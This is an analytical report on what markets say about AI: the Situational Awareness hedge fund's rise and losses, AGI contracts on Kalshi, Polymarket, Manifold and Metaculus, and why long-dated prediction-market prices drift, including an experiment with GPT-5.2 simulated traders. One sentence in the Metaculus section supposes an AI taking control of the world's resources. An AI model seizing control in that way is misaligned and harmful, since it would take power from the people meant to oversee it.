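In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay predicting rapid progress in AI and enormous spending on the equipment to run it. That September he founded a hedge fund to invest based on this view and named it Situational Awareness, after the essay. His reasoning was public, and if prices already reflected it, the fund should have had no particular advantage.

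Fortune (2026) reported in March that the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and that it had also bought CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and the crypto-mining firm Cipher Mining. By the end of that month, the fund held $8.46 billion in positions against chipmakers, according to Bankless' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's 'Situational Awareness' Files 13F Quarterly Investment Disclosure*.

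The table combines the fund's quarterly disclosures to US regulators, compiled in Blarkad's *Situational Awareness LP*, with returns from Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026). The last disclosure comes from 晓静's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026), and the last return comes from Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (2026).

| Period | Disclosed holdings at the end | Return |
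|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $2.1 billion | +67% |
| July–September 2025 | $4.1 billion | +33% |
| October–December 2025 | $5.5 billion | +56% |
| January–June 2026 | $13.7 billion (end of March) | +439% |
| July–September 2026 | $1.6 billion | −65% |

The disclosures leave out short sales and foreign shares, and they count an option at the full value of the shares it covers, so they are only a rough guide to the fund's size. Based on the returns in the table, $1 invested at the start of April 2025 grew to almost $19 by June 2026, then fell to about $6.50 three months later.

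The fund's assets had peaked at about 45 billion dollars. According to NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa*, the fund entered July with 1.60 dollars of shares owned and 1 dollar of shares sold short for every dollar of its capital. With those positions, it would lose 68 per cent of its capital if the shares it owned fell by 30 per cent and those it had shorted rose by 20 per cent. The actual moves were more mixed. Shares it owned in the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia fell by 55 to 65 per cent, and some of the software companies it had bet against rose by up to 50 per cent, but it gained on a bet against Micron.

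*The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what happened next, drawing largely on the *Wall Street Journal*. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet against those holdings, expecting the fund to have to sell. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to raise it, and the sales pushed prices down further. The fund tried to sell part of its stake in the AI company Anthropic, which was not yet publicly traded, but the deal fell through. On 30 July the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's public portfolio at more than 10 per cent below market value. Roytburg puts the fund's borrowing at three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, well above what the July positions imply. The two figures could both be right, because the ratio of debt to capital rises as losses reduce the capital.

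The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that some of the shares recovered soon after the sale. Aschenbrenner later told investors that they should have lost a little over half their money in July instead of two thirds. The extra loss is a fair measure of what the fund paid for borrowing too much, and it had little to do with whether he was right about AI in 2028.

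The gains before July are some evidence that markets had underestimated AI. Investors could have read the essay in June 2024 and bought the same shares, but for two years they evidently didn't buy enough to remove the profit. But this is one fund that took very large risks, and a fund that had lost everything on a similar bet in 2025 would be less famous. The mistake it found also concerned spending on chips and electricity over the next year or two, which investors could have misjudged even if they were right about economic growth in the 2040s.

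Investors still disagree sharply about AI. Analysts expected Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026, to earn revenue of about 130 billion dollars in 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*. Aschenbrenner's fund thought Anthropic's revenue could reach an annual rate of 1.2 trillion dollars by the end of that year. The second figure is a year-end rate rather than a full-year total, but the gap is still huge. The company's accounts will show within about a year which forecast was closer.

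A disagreement about thirty-year bonds has no such date. In his November letter, Aschenbrenner predicted superintelligence by 2028 and a collapse in bond values. Yet the fund's reported bets were on companies, and since July it has stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. So Aschenbrenner, perhaps the best-known investor who expects superintelligence within two years, is doing little to push bond yields towards the level his forecast implies.

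## What prediction markets and forecasting platforms say about AI

A prediction-market contract specifies an event and a deadline, so its outcome can settle a disagreement about AI that trading thirty-year bonds might never settle. In 2026, people could bet on whether a company would announce artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person), or forecast when a system would pass a list of tests. The resulting figures seem easier to interpret than a bond yield, but they aren't interchangeable across platforms, which use different stakes and ask about different events.

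Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, bet real money. The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare carries some of Kalshi's contracts, and its pages *When will any company achieve AGI?* and *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* give the rules and prices of two. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* is a bet on how much the company will be worth when it first sells shares to the public.

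Manifold uses play money, so its traders risk little more than their reputation on the site. In its market *AGI When?*, they bet on when an AI will pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges talk to people and a machine and try to identify the machine. Another Manifold market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, copies a question from Metaculus, where forecasters don't bet. They earn points for accuracy, and a few win small prizes in tournaments.

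| Platform | Event | End date | Price or forecast | Money or people involved | Date read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, via Solflare | Any company announces that it has achieved AGI | End of 2030 | 73% | Real money | 8 June 2026 |
| Kalshi, via Solflare | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | End of 2029 | 44% | Real money | 3 April 2026 |
| Polymarket | Anthropic is worth $1.50–1.75 trillion at its share listing | End of 2027 | 65.5% | Real money, $319,365 traded on all valuations | 4 November 2026 |
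| Manifold | An AI passes a demanding Turing test | 2050 | Average 2046 | Play money, 1,100 traders | May 2026 |
| Manifold | A system passes Metaculus' tests for general AI | 2100 | Average 2036 | Play money, 23 traders | April 2026 |
| Metaculus | A system passes an easier list of tests ("weakly general AI") | Open-ended | Median 3 September 2027 | Unpaid, 1,800 forecasters | 26 October 2026 |
| Metaculus | A system passes the tests for general AI | 2199 | Median 8 November 2030 | Unpaid, 1,900 forecasters | 26 October 2026 |

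The Metaculus median is the date by which its forecasters collectively give the event a 50% chance of happening. Manifold reports an average year, which is usually later because a small chance that AGI takes a century pushes the average later but barely changes the median. This may partly explain why Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question had an average of 2036 in April, when the Metaculus median was around 2032.

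### An announcement, a test and a boom

Kalshi's broader contract pays out if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI. The announcement must be explicit, so phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" do not count. Any listed company qualifies, but a private company qualifies only if at least two major business news outlets have covered it. For the OpenAI contract, Kalshi relies on OpenAI's word alone. Neither contract requires anyone to test the system, so an exaggerated claim would trigger a payout, but building AGI without announcing it would not.

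Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (September 2026) reported that the head of Nvidia had made this claim. On a literal reading of Kalshi's rules, his claim would not be enough for a Yes resolution unless Nvidia officially announced that it had achieved AGI itself. Someone who had bet on the technology could reasonably object to that distinction.

Kalshi's prices also make more sense as bets on announcements. In June, the broader contract stood at 64 per cent for an announcement before 2029, 71 per cent before 2030 and 73 per cent before 2031. These prices imply that if no company has made the announcement by the start of 2029, there is a 19 per cent chance that one will that year. If none has by the start of 2030, the chance for that year is only 7 per cent. There is no obvious reason why the technology should suddenly become less likely to arrive, but traders may think that any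 company inclined to make the claim will have made it by then. The last price may also be off because the end date is distant or because too few people trade that contract to correct it.

Metaculus asks about tests instead. Its question on weakly general AI began with four, set out in an early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system must do all of the following:

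- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won silver in the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer runs;
- score at least 90 per cent on puzzles that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

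A confident and credible statement from the developers can settle the question. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen vote on it. The answer is then the date on which someone first described the system in public, which could be long before the vote. This helps explain why the forecast in October 2026 put a quarter of the probability before 23 September, which had already passed. Some forecasters had probably left old predictions in place, but others may have thought that an existing system would eventually qualify. A company may also have no commercial reason to test how well its best model plays an old Atari game.

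An AI could pass tests without transforming the economy. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* recommends a different Metaculus question, Matthew Barnett's on when world energy use will first be more than 30 per cent higher than in any previous year. An economic boom would probably cause such a jump. So might an AI that took control of the world's resources, even if the human economy collapsed and GDP fell.

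Metaculus forecasters do not seem to expect growth to reach Chow and colleagues' threshold of 30 per cent a year soon after AGI. Their median forecast for world growth five years after AGI is 7.4 per cent a year, and the middle half of the distribution runs from 3.4 to 11.6 per cent. They also expect only about 40 per cent of Americans to have jobs by then, compared with around 60 per cent now. In several of the models described earlier, rapid growth that leaves many workers behind keeps safe interest rates low. But only 35 people answered the question about growth, and only 28 answered the one about jobs. The forecast of a 1 per cent chance of extinction within five years of AGI comes from 168 people, who would not lose points if they were wrong.

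Metaculus also has a question on the number of months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, which is close to asking about an intelligence explosion. The median forecast is 28 months, with a 25% chance of less than eight and a half. Adding 28 months to the median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. It seems strange to expect superintelligence before general AI, but medians do not add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. The tests for general AI also include one that a superintelligence without a body might fail.

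### One question over twenty months

Metaculus opened its question on general AI in August 2020. To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges try hard to expose the machine. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from instructions, average 90 per cent on a broad set of academic exams, and solve 90 per cent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt.

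Language models have improved much faster at exams and programming than robots have at delicate assembly, so building the model car may well be the last test an AI passes. In that case, the forecast depends heavily on progress in robotics. The question would stay open even if an AI did most of the world's office work, as long as it couldn't assemble the car.

The early figures come from copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the February and March 2026 figures from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and the last two from Metaculus' own list of questions.

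| Date read | Median forecast | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 |
| 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | 4.0 |

Forecasters moved the date back by three years in the first twelve months, then brought it forward by almost two years between July and October 2026. They were still unsure in October, when the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Some of the early change may reflect a change in who was answering, since the number of forecasters rose from 1,499 to 1,741 between February and August 2025.

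Andrews and Farboodi's evidence from bond yields relies on changes in the forecast for the first general AI system, which they used to decide which model releases were good news. The median forecast moved seven months earlier between 26 February and 15 March 2026. Moves that large within a few weeks could reflect real news about AI, but they could also come from a change in the mix of forecasters or a new opinion about robots, neither of which would give a bond trader much reason to act.

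### Where the money goes

Most of the money on prediction markets goes into bets that settle quickly. Sport made up 81 per cent of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37 per cent of Polymarket's in January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. The popular bets on AI concern the next model. The Information reported in late 2025 that people had staked nearly $10 million on the latest OpenAI release. On the same platforms, traders gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 per cent chance of announcing AGI in 2026.

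Distant contracts can attract some money too. One Kalshi contract pays out if Elon Musk visits Mars before August 2099. By April 2026, people had traded about 116,000 of these contracts, according to the dataset *kalshi scraper*. Each pays one dollar, so the two sides had staked about $116,000 between them, roughly one eightieth of the sum staked on the OpenAI release. About 40,000 contracts were still open. A bet on Musk and Mars is more entertaining than most, so a contract on economic growth in the 2040s might attract much less money.

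A contract's end date can mislead, since some contracts settle early. Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's valuation ran to the end of 2027, but the company listed its shares about two weeks after the date of the price in the table. A bet that a company will announce AGI before 2031 could pay out next month, while a bet against it can't pay out until the deadline.

Short-term contracts can still be informative about the AI industry. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which some observers saw as an attempt to ruin the company. Astral Codex Ten followed a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would be valued at $500 billion or more that year. The implied probability fell from 90 to 76 per cent, then recovered to 83. Traders evidently decided within days that the designation would do limited damage.

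### From a price to a belief

The price a prediction market displays may not be one at which anyone can trade. On 4 November, Polymarket displayed 7 per cent for an Anthropic valuation between $2.00 and $2.25 trillion. This was the midpoint between the 11.1 cents a buyer would have had to pay and the 3.2 cents at which a trader could in effect sell, by paying 96.8 cents to bet against it. Neither a trader who put the chance at 4 per cent nor one who put it at 11 would have had a reason to trade.

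If traders stake everything whenever they disagree with the price, as Manski's argument assumes, their average belief may be far from even a precise price. For a contract priced at π, the average belief can be anywhere from π² to 2π − π².

| Kalshi contract | Price | Lowest average belief | Highest average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 15% | 2% | 28% |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | 44% | 19% | 69% |
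| Any company announces AGI before 2031 | 73% | 53% | 93% |

Under the logarithmic utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume in their reply, the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth. This removes Manski's wide range, but the price still depends on how wealth is distributed among traders. Suppose a thousand traders with $1,000 each think there is a 34 per cent chance that OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030, and one trader with $1 million thinks there is a 54 per cent chance. The price will be 44 per cent, even though all but one of the traders put the chance at 34 per cent.

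Weighting traders' opinions by wealth helps if rich traders became rich by forecasting well. The developer of one AI forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Under the log-utility model, that developer's opinion now counts about 55,000 times as much as it did before. But skill at predicting this month's news may be of little help in predicting AGI in 2030.

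### What the track records cover

The best evidence that prediction markets work comes from elections. Joyce Berg and colleagues compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from the five US presidential campaigns between 1988 and 2004. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) recounts that the market was closer to the result than the polls 74 per cent of the time, and that its average error on the eve of the vote was 1.33 percentage points. More than 100 days before the vote, the market beat the polls in 451 of 596 comparisons, according to *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026).

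The sample is smaller than it looks, because all 964 polls concern the same five elections. If the market happened to be right about one of them, it would beat dozens of polls at once. Polls are also a weak benchmark months before an election, because they measure how people would vote today and do not predict how opinion will change.

Other studies have found prediction markets less accurate. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen studied 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade and found that prices were fairly accurate close to the end date but biased when it was far off. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang examined more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 US campaign and found that 93 per cent of PredictIt's markets pointed towards the right outcome, against 78 per cent of Kalshi's and 67 per cent of those on Polymarket, the platform journalists quoted most. Some of the difference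 may come from PredictIt offering easier questions.

Metaculus-style forecasting has a good record over months. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the people with the best results in forecasting tournaments, predicted which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. In September 2026, an AI system won Metaculus' seasonal tournament for the first time. But 300 days is much shorter than the four years until the median forecast date for general AI.

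The closest thing to a test of forecasts about AGI itself is inconclusive so far. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes an earlier forecast for weakly general AI. By October 2026, the median forecast was September 2027, a modest delay if the new date holds. But the old forecast could still prove right if the vote on an existing system eventually goes in that system's favour.

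### Insiders and manipulators

An employee of an AI lab may know a model's release date weeks before the public does. The Information reported that AI companies were trying to stop their staff from using confidential information to bet. Kalshi's rules for the broader AGI contract also bar trading by anyone with important non-public information and by employees of the news outlets it uses to verify an announcement.

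Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for anyone who wants an accurate price. That is probably right for a contract on a release next week. If an employee who knows the date buys until the price reaches 95 cents, everyone else can infer that the release is likely. The argument is weaker over a longer period, because people who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading, leaving insiders with nobody to trade with. Insiders also have little private knowledge about 2031, so the ban removes less information from the price of the AGI contract than from the price of a contract on the next model.

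Insiders who can influence the outcome are a bigger problem. Suppose a communications manager has bought 100,000 contracts on an AGI announcement at 15 cents each. She makes $85,000 if the press release claims "AGI" and loses $15,000 if it claims "AGI-level" performance, even though the system is the same. Her trades would therefore make the price a better forecast of the press release but a worse guide to the technology.

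Outsiders can move prices too, especially where few people trade. In Polymarket's 2024 presidential election market, a trade of a given size moved the price more than ten times as much early on as close to the vote. AGI contracts with distant deadlines are probably more like the early market.

Play money makes this worse because traders risk no real money when they move a price. Manifold's *AGI When?* market had an average date of 2034 in May 2025 and 2046 a year later. Metaculus' median moved much less over roughly the same period, so the twelve-year shift is more likely to come from Manifold's traders or how the market works than from news about AI.

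Nechepurenko proposes an index to distinguish serious price changes from fleeting ones. It multiplies three numbers, which measure whether the move lasts, whether traders mostly agree on the direction, and whether many people drove it. After the Biden–Trump debate in June 2024, Polymarket's price for Trump rose 11 cents but was up only 2 cents four hours later. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, it rose 11 cents and stayed there. The index is about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the shooting.

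The contrast between the two price paths is clearer than the index. Nechepurenko had no data on how concentrated the trading was, so the third number is an assumption, and the second rests partly on judgement. The index also rises when most trades are in the same direction, a pattern a manipulator with several accounts would produce.

### Prices that change the outcome

A published price can affect the event it is meant to forecast. Nechepurenko expresses this as O = f(X, p, ε), where O is the outcome, X is its ordinary causes, p is the market price and ε is chance. If a change in p changes O, the price is partly a forecast of its own effects. After the 2024 debate, Polymarket's odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19 to 50 per cent within a day, and donors could see those odds when deciding whether to donate to him. Research on elections suggests that such effects are mixed and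 that people often exaggerate them.

AI companies and their investors could respond in the same way. A high price on an AGI announcement might help a laboratory raise money and hire researchers, which would make the announcement more likely. It might also alarm regulators. Suppose an announcement has a 70 per cent chance if regulators do nothing and a 30 per cent chance if they step in, which they do whenever the price goes above 50. A price of 70 would then be too high and a price of 30 too low. The price would probably hover around 50, and it would reflect the regulators' threshold and very little about AI.

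OpenAI now has a commercial link with Kalshi, which also lists contracts on OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users Kalshi's odds on football matches (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*). Displaying these odds won't affect how footballers play, but if ChatGPT displayed odds on an AGI announcement, OpenAI would be showing users odds on its own decision.

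### Why expert forecasts are so much later

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Kalshi traders gave a 73 per cent chance of an AGI announcement before 2031, and Metaculus forecasters gave a 50 per cent chance of general AI by November 2030.

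Much of this gap comes from the panel's definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could agree with all three forecasts, because a company could announce AGI, and a robot could build the model car, while good lawyers and editors were still doing better work than any AI.

The panel's dates also leave out futures in which AGI does not arrive this century, while the Metaculus figures include futures in which it never arrives. Multiplying the 80 per cent by the even chance of arrival by 2050 gives an overall chance of only about 40 per cent by that year, though multiplying medians is only approximate. The Metaculus forecast is also about six months newer than the survey, and its median moved by almost two years in about three months.

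The forecasters also differ. The institute invites its experts, whereas anyone can join Metaculus, and people who expect AGI soon may be more eager to answer questions about it. Kalshi's traders can lose money, which should discourage careless answers, but wealthier traders can influence the price more. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress, so the experts' later dates are not necessarily more reliable.

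The institute could find out how much experts and traders really disagree by asking its panel Kalshi's exact question and recording the contract's price on the same day. If the experts also put the chance of an announcement before 2031 at around 73 per cent, most of the apparent disagreement would be about what counts as AGI.

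## How a long wait distorts prediction-market prices

A prediction market usually holds a trader's stake until the event is decided. A bet on next month's election costs her almost no interest, but a bet on the economy of 2046 could cost her twenty years of it. Markets on distant events therefore attract less trading and produce less accurate prices, which economists call the long-horizon problem.

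### Prices at which nobody trades

Suppose everyone believes an event has a 5 per cent chance of happening in ten years' time, and safe bonds pay 5 per cent a year. A "yes" contract pays a dollar if the event happens, and a "no" contract pays a dollar if it doesn't. The platform pays no interest.

A dollar in bonds grows to $1.63 over the ten years, so a trader who cares only about her average return will pay at most a contract's average payoff divided by 1.63. That makes "yes" worth 5/1.63 = 3.1 cents to her and "no" worth 95/1.63 = 58.3 cents.

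Buying "no" at 58.3 cents means betting against "yes" at 41.7 cents. Nobody wants to buy "yes" above 3.1 cents or bet against it below 41.7 cents, so no one has a reason to trade at any price between the two, even though everyone agrees that the chance is 5 per cent.

The gap arises because the platform collects the money for its payouts up front. One "yes" and one "no" together pay exactly a dollar whatever happens, so the pair is equivalent to a safe ten-year bond. Such a bond is worth 61.4 cents today, but the two traders must together pay a full dollar for the pair. The 38.6-cent difference is the interest they lose by waiting.

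People who disagree may still trade, but only if their estimates differ by more than the interest a dollar would have earned.

| Years until the event | "Yes" prices at which nobody trades, if all believe 5% | Disagreement needed for a trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 to 9.5 cents | 5 points |
| 2 | 4.5 to 13.8 cents | 10 points |
| 5 | 3.9 to 25.6 cents | 28 points |
| 10 | 3.1 to 41.7 cents | 63 points |
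| 20 | 1.9 to 64.2 cents | No disagreement is enough |

Money in bonds doubles in about fourteen years. If a contract pays $1 after a longer wait than that, someone certain of "yes" would pay less than 50 cents for the "yes" side, and someone certain of "no" would pay less than 50 cents for the "no" side, so together they would not put up the $1 needed to fund it.

Selling early doesn't help much. If "yes" trades at 30 cents, a trader can buy "no" for 70 cents and sell it eight years later for up to 86 cents. She makes at most 23 per cent, while bonds would have returned 48 per cent.

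### Why the price moves towards 50 cents

The example does not determine where in the range the price will fall. In two models of traders with differing beliefs, the price is too close to 50 cents.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, start with Manski's traders, who stake everything they have whenever they disagree with the price, and make them wait for their winnings. Let p be the price and q a trader's own estimate of the probability. If she values a dollar today as much as R dollars at the end, her rule is:

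buy "yes" if q > pR

buy "no" if q < 1 − (1 − p)R

Suppose R is 1.1 and the price is 80 cents. A trader buys "yes" only if she puts the chance above 88 per cent, and "no" only if she puts it below 78. The wait therefore deters people whose estimates are up to eight points above the price or up to two points below it. If estimates cluster around a typical value, more "yes" buyers than "no" buyers drop out, and the price falls. At a price of 20 cents, more "no" buyers drop out, and the price rises.

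Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, starts from the return that a stake could have earned elsewhere. In the version that Maresca sets out, traders dislike risk and buy more contracts the further their estimate is from the price. Someone with wealth w and risk aversion α (alpha) buys this many "yes" contracts:

(w/α) × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p − ψ))]

Here ψ (psi) is 1 − 1/R, the part of each future dollar that she loses by waiting. In the ten-year example, it was 38.6 cents. She buys nothing if the bracketed term is negative.

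The bias arises because the two sides of a bet put up different amounts of money. Paying 18 cents for a contract worth 20 brings an average return of 11 per cent, but paying 80 cents for one worth 82 brings only 2.5 per cent. If bonds would return 10 per cent over the same period, only the cheaper contract is worth buying. Traders therefore push low prices up more readily than down.

Antweiler's bracket equals zero when q = pR, the point at which Page and Clemen's traders start to buy, and the two models' conditions for betting against the event also match. The important difference is why traders want compensation for waiting. If they give up only the return available elsewhere, a platform can remove the problem by paying that return. But Page and Clemen also allow for traders who are impatient or want to bet the same money again next week, and a bank's rate of interest may not be enough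 for them.

### The evidence from Intrade

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on 512,612 transactions from their 1,787 Intrade markets, which opened between August 2002 and February 2007. The average market lasted 205 days and the longest 649. They combined related markets into 597 groups so that dozens of contracts on one election would not count as dozens of independent tests.

| Price of the contract | How often the event happened, all markets | How often it happened, political markets |
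|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

Prices were biased towards 50 cents, and the bias was larger when more than 100 days remained. The pattern held for both political and non-political events, though splitting the data made the estimates less precise.

The model fits less well at extreme prices. If savings accounts pay 5 per cent, nobody should buy a one-year contract above about 95 cents or bet against one below about 5 cents, but people on Intrade did. Page and Clemen suggest that some of them enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the published price. That is worrying for very long contracts, because the traders least put off by the wait may be those who care least about accuracy.

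Trading to correct the bias was not obviously worthwhile either. Page and Clemen tested a simple rule of buying every contract priced above 50 cents and betting against every contract priced below. In the later half of their data, the rule returned 9.55 per cent on average, too little to attract a trader who discounted future money at 25 per cent a year.

*Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) found that the Iowa markets beat the polls even months before an election. This is little evidence that a long wait would not distort the price of an event with a 5 per cent chance, because the contracts studied pay in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote. In a close two-party race these contracts trade near 50 cents, where both sides stake about the same amount and the wait should cause little bias.

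### An experiment with simulated traders

In real markets, distant events differ from near ones in ways other than the wait, so Maresca isolated the effect of the wait by having language models trade with one another. Each session had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with $10,000 each. Each trader estimated the chance of an event from a private sample of 200 random draws. The true chance was 5 or 95 per cent.

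The traders bought and sold contracts for ten rounds, then divided their remaining cash between a safe asset and a risky one. In half the sessions, the event was four days away and both assets earned almost nothing. In the other half, the event was two years away, and the safe asset returned 8 per cent while the risky one returned an average of 20 per cent. Maresca also varied whether traders earned the safe return on the value of their contracts, and ran 100 sessions of each combination.

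| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Total trading | $135,000 | $120,000 | $144,000 | $157,000 |
| Final gap between offers to buy and sell | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 1.1 cents | 2.3 cents |

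Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model predicted that, two years ahead, a contract on an event with a 5 per cent chance would trade at about 11.5 cents, a bias of roughly 6 percentage points. In the experiment, the longer wait increased the average error by only 0.72 points. Interest cut that increase to 0.12 points and raised the share of wealth held in contracts from 17 to 62 per cent.

Maresca measured the average size of the errors in either direction, while the model predicts how far prices are biased in one direction, so the 0.72 points can't be compared directly with the predicted 6. If the four-day errors followed a bell curve centered on zero, adding a bias of about 2 points would increase their average size by 0.72 points. That bias is still much smaller than the model predicts.

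The result also depends on which price Maresca used. The main figures use the price of the last trade. With the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, the final error rose by only 0.40 points, and both this rise and the improvement from interest could be due to chance. The effect on how much money traders put into the market is much larger and clearer.

Maresca contrasts the small effect with biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen supposedly found more than 100 days ahead, but their article doesn't give that range. It reports that, over all horizons, events priced at 20 cents happened 4.7 points less often than the price implied, and that political events at that price happened 10.9 per cent of the time. Maresca also suggests that real long-range markets may look worse because people know less about distant events. Ignorance alone does not explain why only 15 per cent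 of events priced at 20 cents happened, because traders who know little can still be right on average, and then 20 per cent should have happened.

### From two years to twenty

Simulated traders are a reasonable way to test whether the opportunity cost of a stake can deter trading at all, but they are less useful for predicting how many people would trade. The software prompted every trader for a decision in each round and reminded it of the returns available elsewhere, whereas real people can ignore a market that doesn't interest them. After trial runs, Maresca also dropped traders with low risk tolerance because they rarely bought contracts.

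It is also unclear whether the models behaved like people with the attitudes to risk they were assigned. In the published transcript, a trader with "medium" risk tolerance first put the chance of the event at 6.4 per cent. It ended up with 56,257 "yes" contracts at 6 cents, worth about a third of its money. A person who balanced risk against return would hardly bet that much on an unlikely event for such a small expected gain.

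The length of the wait is a bigger obstacle. At the experiment's safe rate of about 4 per cent a year, a dollar grows by 8 per cent in two years but by 119 per cent in twenty. If everyone gives an event a 5 per cent chance, nobody has a reason to trade at prices between 4.6 and 12 cents when the wait is two years, or between 2.3 and 57 cents when it is twenty. The errors in the experiment were small enough to fit inside the narrower range. They don't show where a price would settle in the wider one, and multiplying 0.72 by ten would be guesswork. Extrapolating from Intrade is no better, since Maresca found that Page and Clemen's fitted curve implies biases of more than 30 points at two years, which is implausible.

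A twenty-year market also carries risks that the experiment left out. Traders have to trust that the platform will survive, and Intrade closed in 2013. If traders think a platform has a 2 per cent chance each year of failing and losing their money, that deters them about as much as an extra two percentage points of interest elsewhere. But news would keep arriving, and a trader who foresaw it could profit from the change in price without waiting for the market to resolve.

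Many contracts on AI pay out as soon as the event happens, which further complicates their prices. Suppose everyone gives AGI an even chance of arriving within twenty years, with the same hazard rate throughout, and bonds pay 5 per cent. A "yes" contract that paid only at the end would be worth 19 cents, but one that pays on arrival is worth about 34. A "no" contract can pay only at the deadline, so it is worth 19 cents in either case. Nobody would then trade at "yes" prices between 34 and 81 cents. That range extends further above 50 cents than below it, so the price is more likely to be too high than too low.

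### Paying interest on stakes

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as cash in October 2024, at 4.05 per cent a year. It now pays 3.50 per cent and can change the rate at any time. Only eligible US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250 earn interest. It builds up daily on the value of a trader's contracts at the last traded price. If she buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price halves, she earns interest on $250 rather than the $500 she spent.

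If safe bonds pay 5 per cent, the interest Kalshi pays makes up for about 70 per cent of the cost of waiting. In the ten-year example, the range of prices at which nobody trades shrinks from 3–42 cents to 4–20 cents. Over twenty years, the range is still 3–37 cents. For a contract that ends in four or five years, the remaining distortion is fairly small. When Kalshi's contract on an AGI announcement before 2031 stood at 73 cents in June 2026, the wait would have deterred only traders who put the chance between about 71 and 78 per cent.

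Polymarket pays 4 per cent interest on certain contracts "to keep long-term pricing accurate". Polymarket Guide gives the same rate. The company pays the interest from its own funds and reserves the right to cap it. Early in 2026 the eligible contracts covered 13 events, all political and none later than the 2028 US elections.

In Polymarket's example, a trader earns interest on 30,000 "yes" and 10,000 "no" shares in the same event. Someone who held equal numbers of each would face no risk from the outcome and still earn about 4 per cent a year. Interest may therefore attract some money from savers with no opinion about the event, which would make a market look busier without making its price more accurate.

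Intrade paid a bank's rate of interest on balances above $20,000, but its prices were still biased when the end date was far off. Page and Clemen point out that a skilled trader who makes 2 per cent on each bet can earn over 10 per cent from five bets in a row, so a bank's rate does not compensate her for tying up her money in a long bet. Interest may have worked so well for Maresca's traders partly because they had only one market to bet in.

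### Holding stakes in shares or bonds

Antweiler proposed that the operator invest traders' money in a diversified portfolio whose returns suit their differing attitudes to risk. Traders could then bet on an outcome in 2046 without giving up twenty years of stock market growth.

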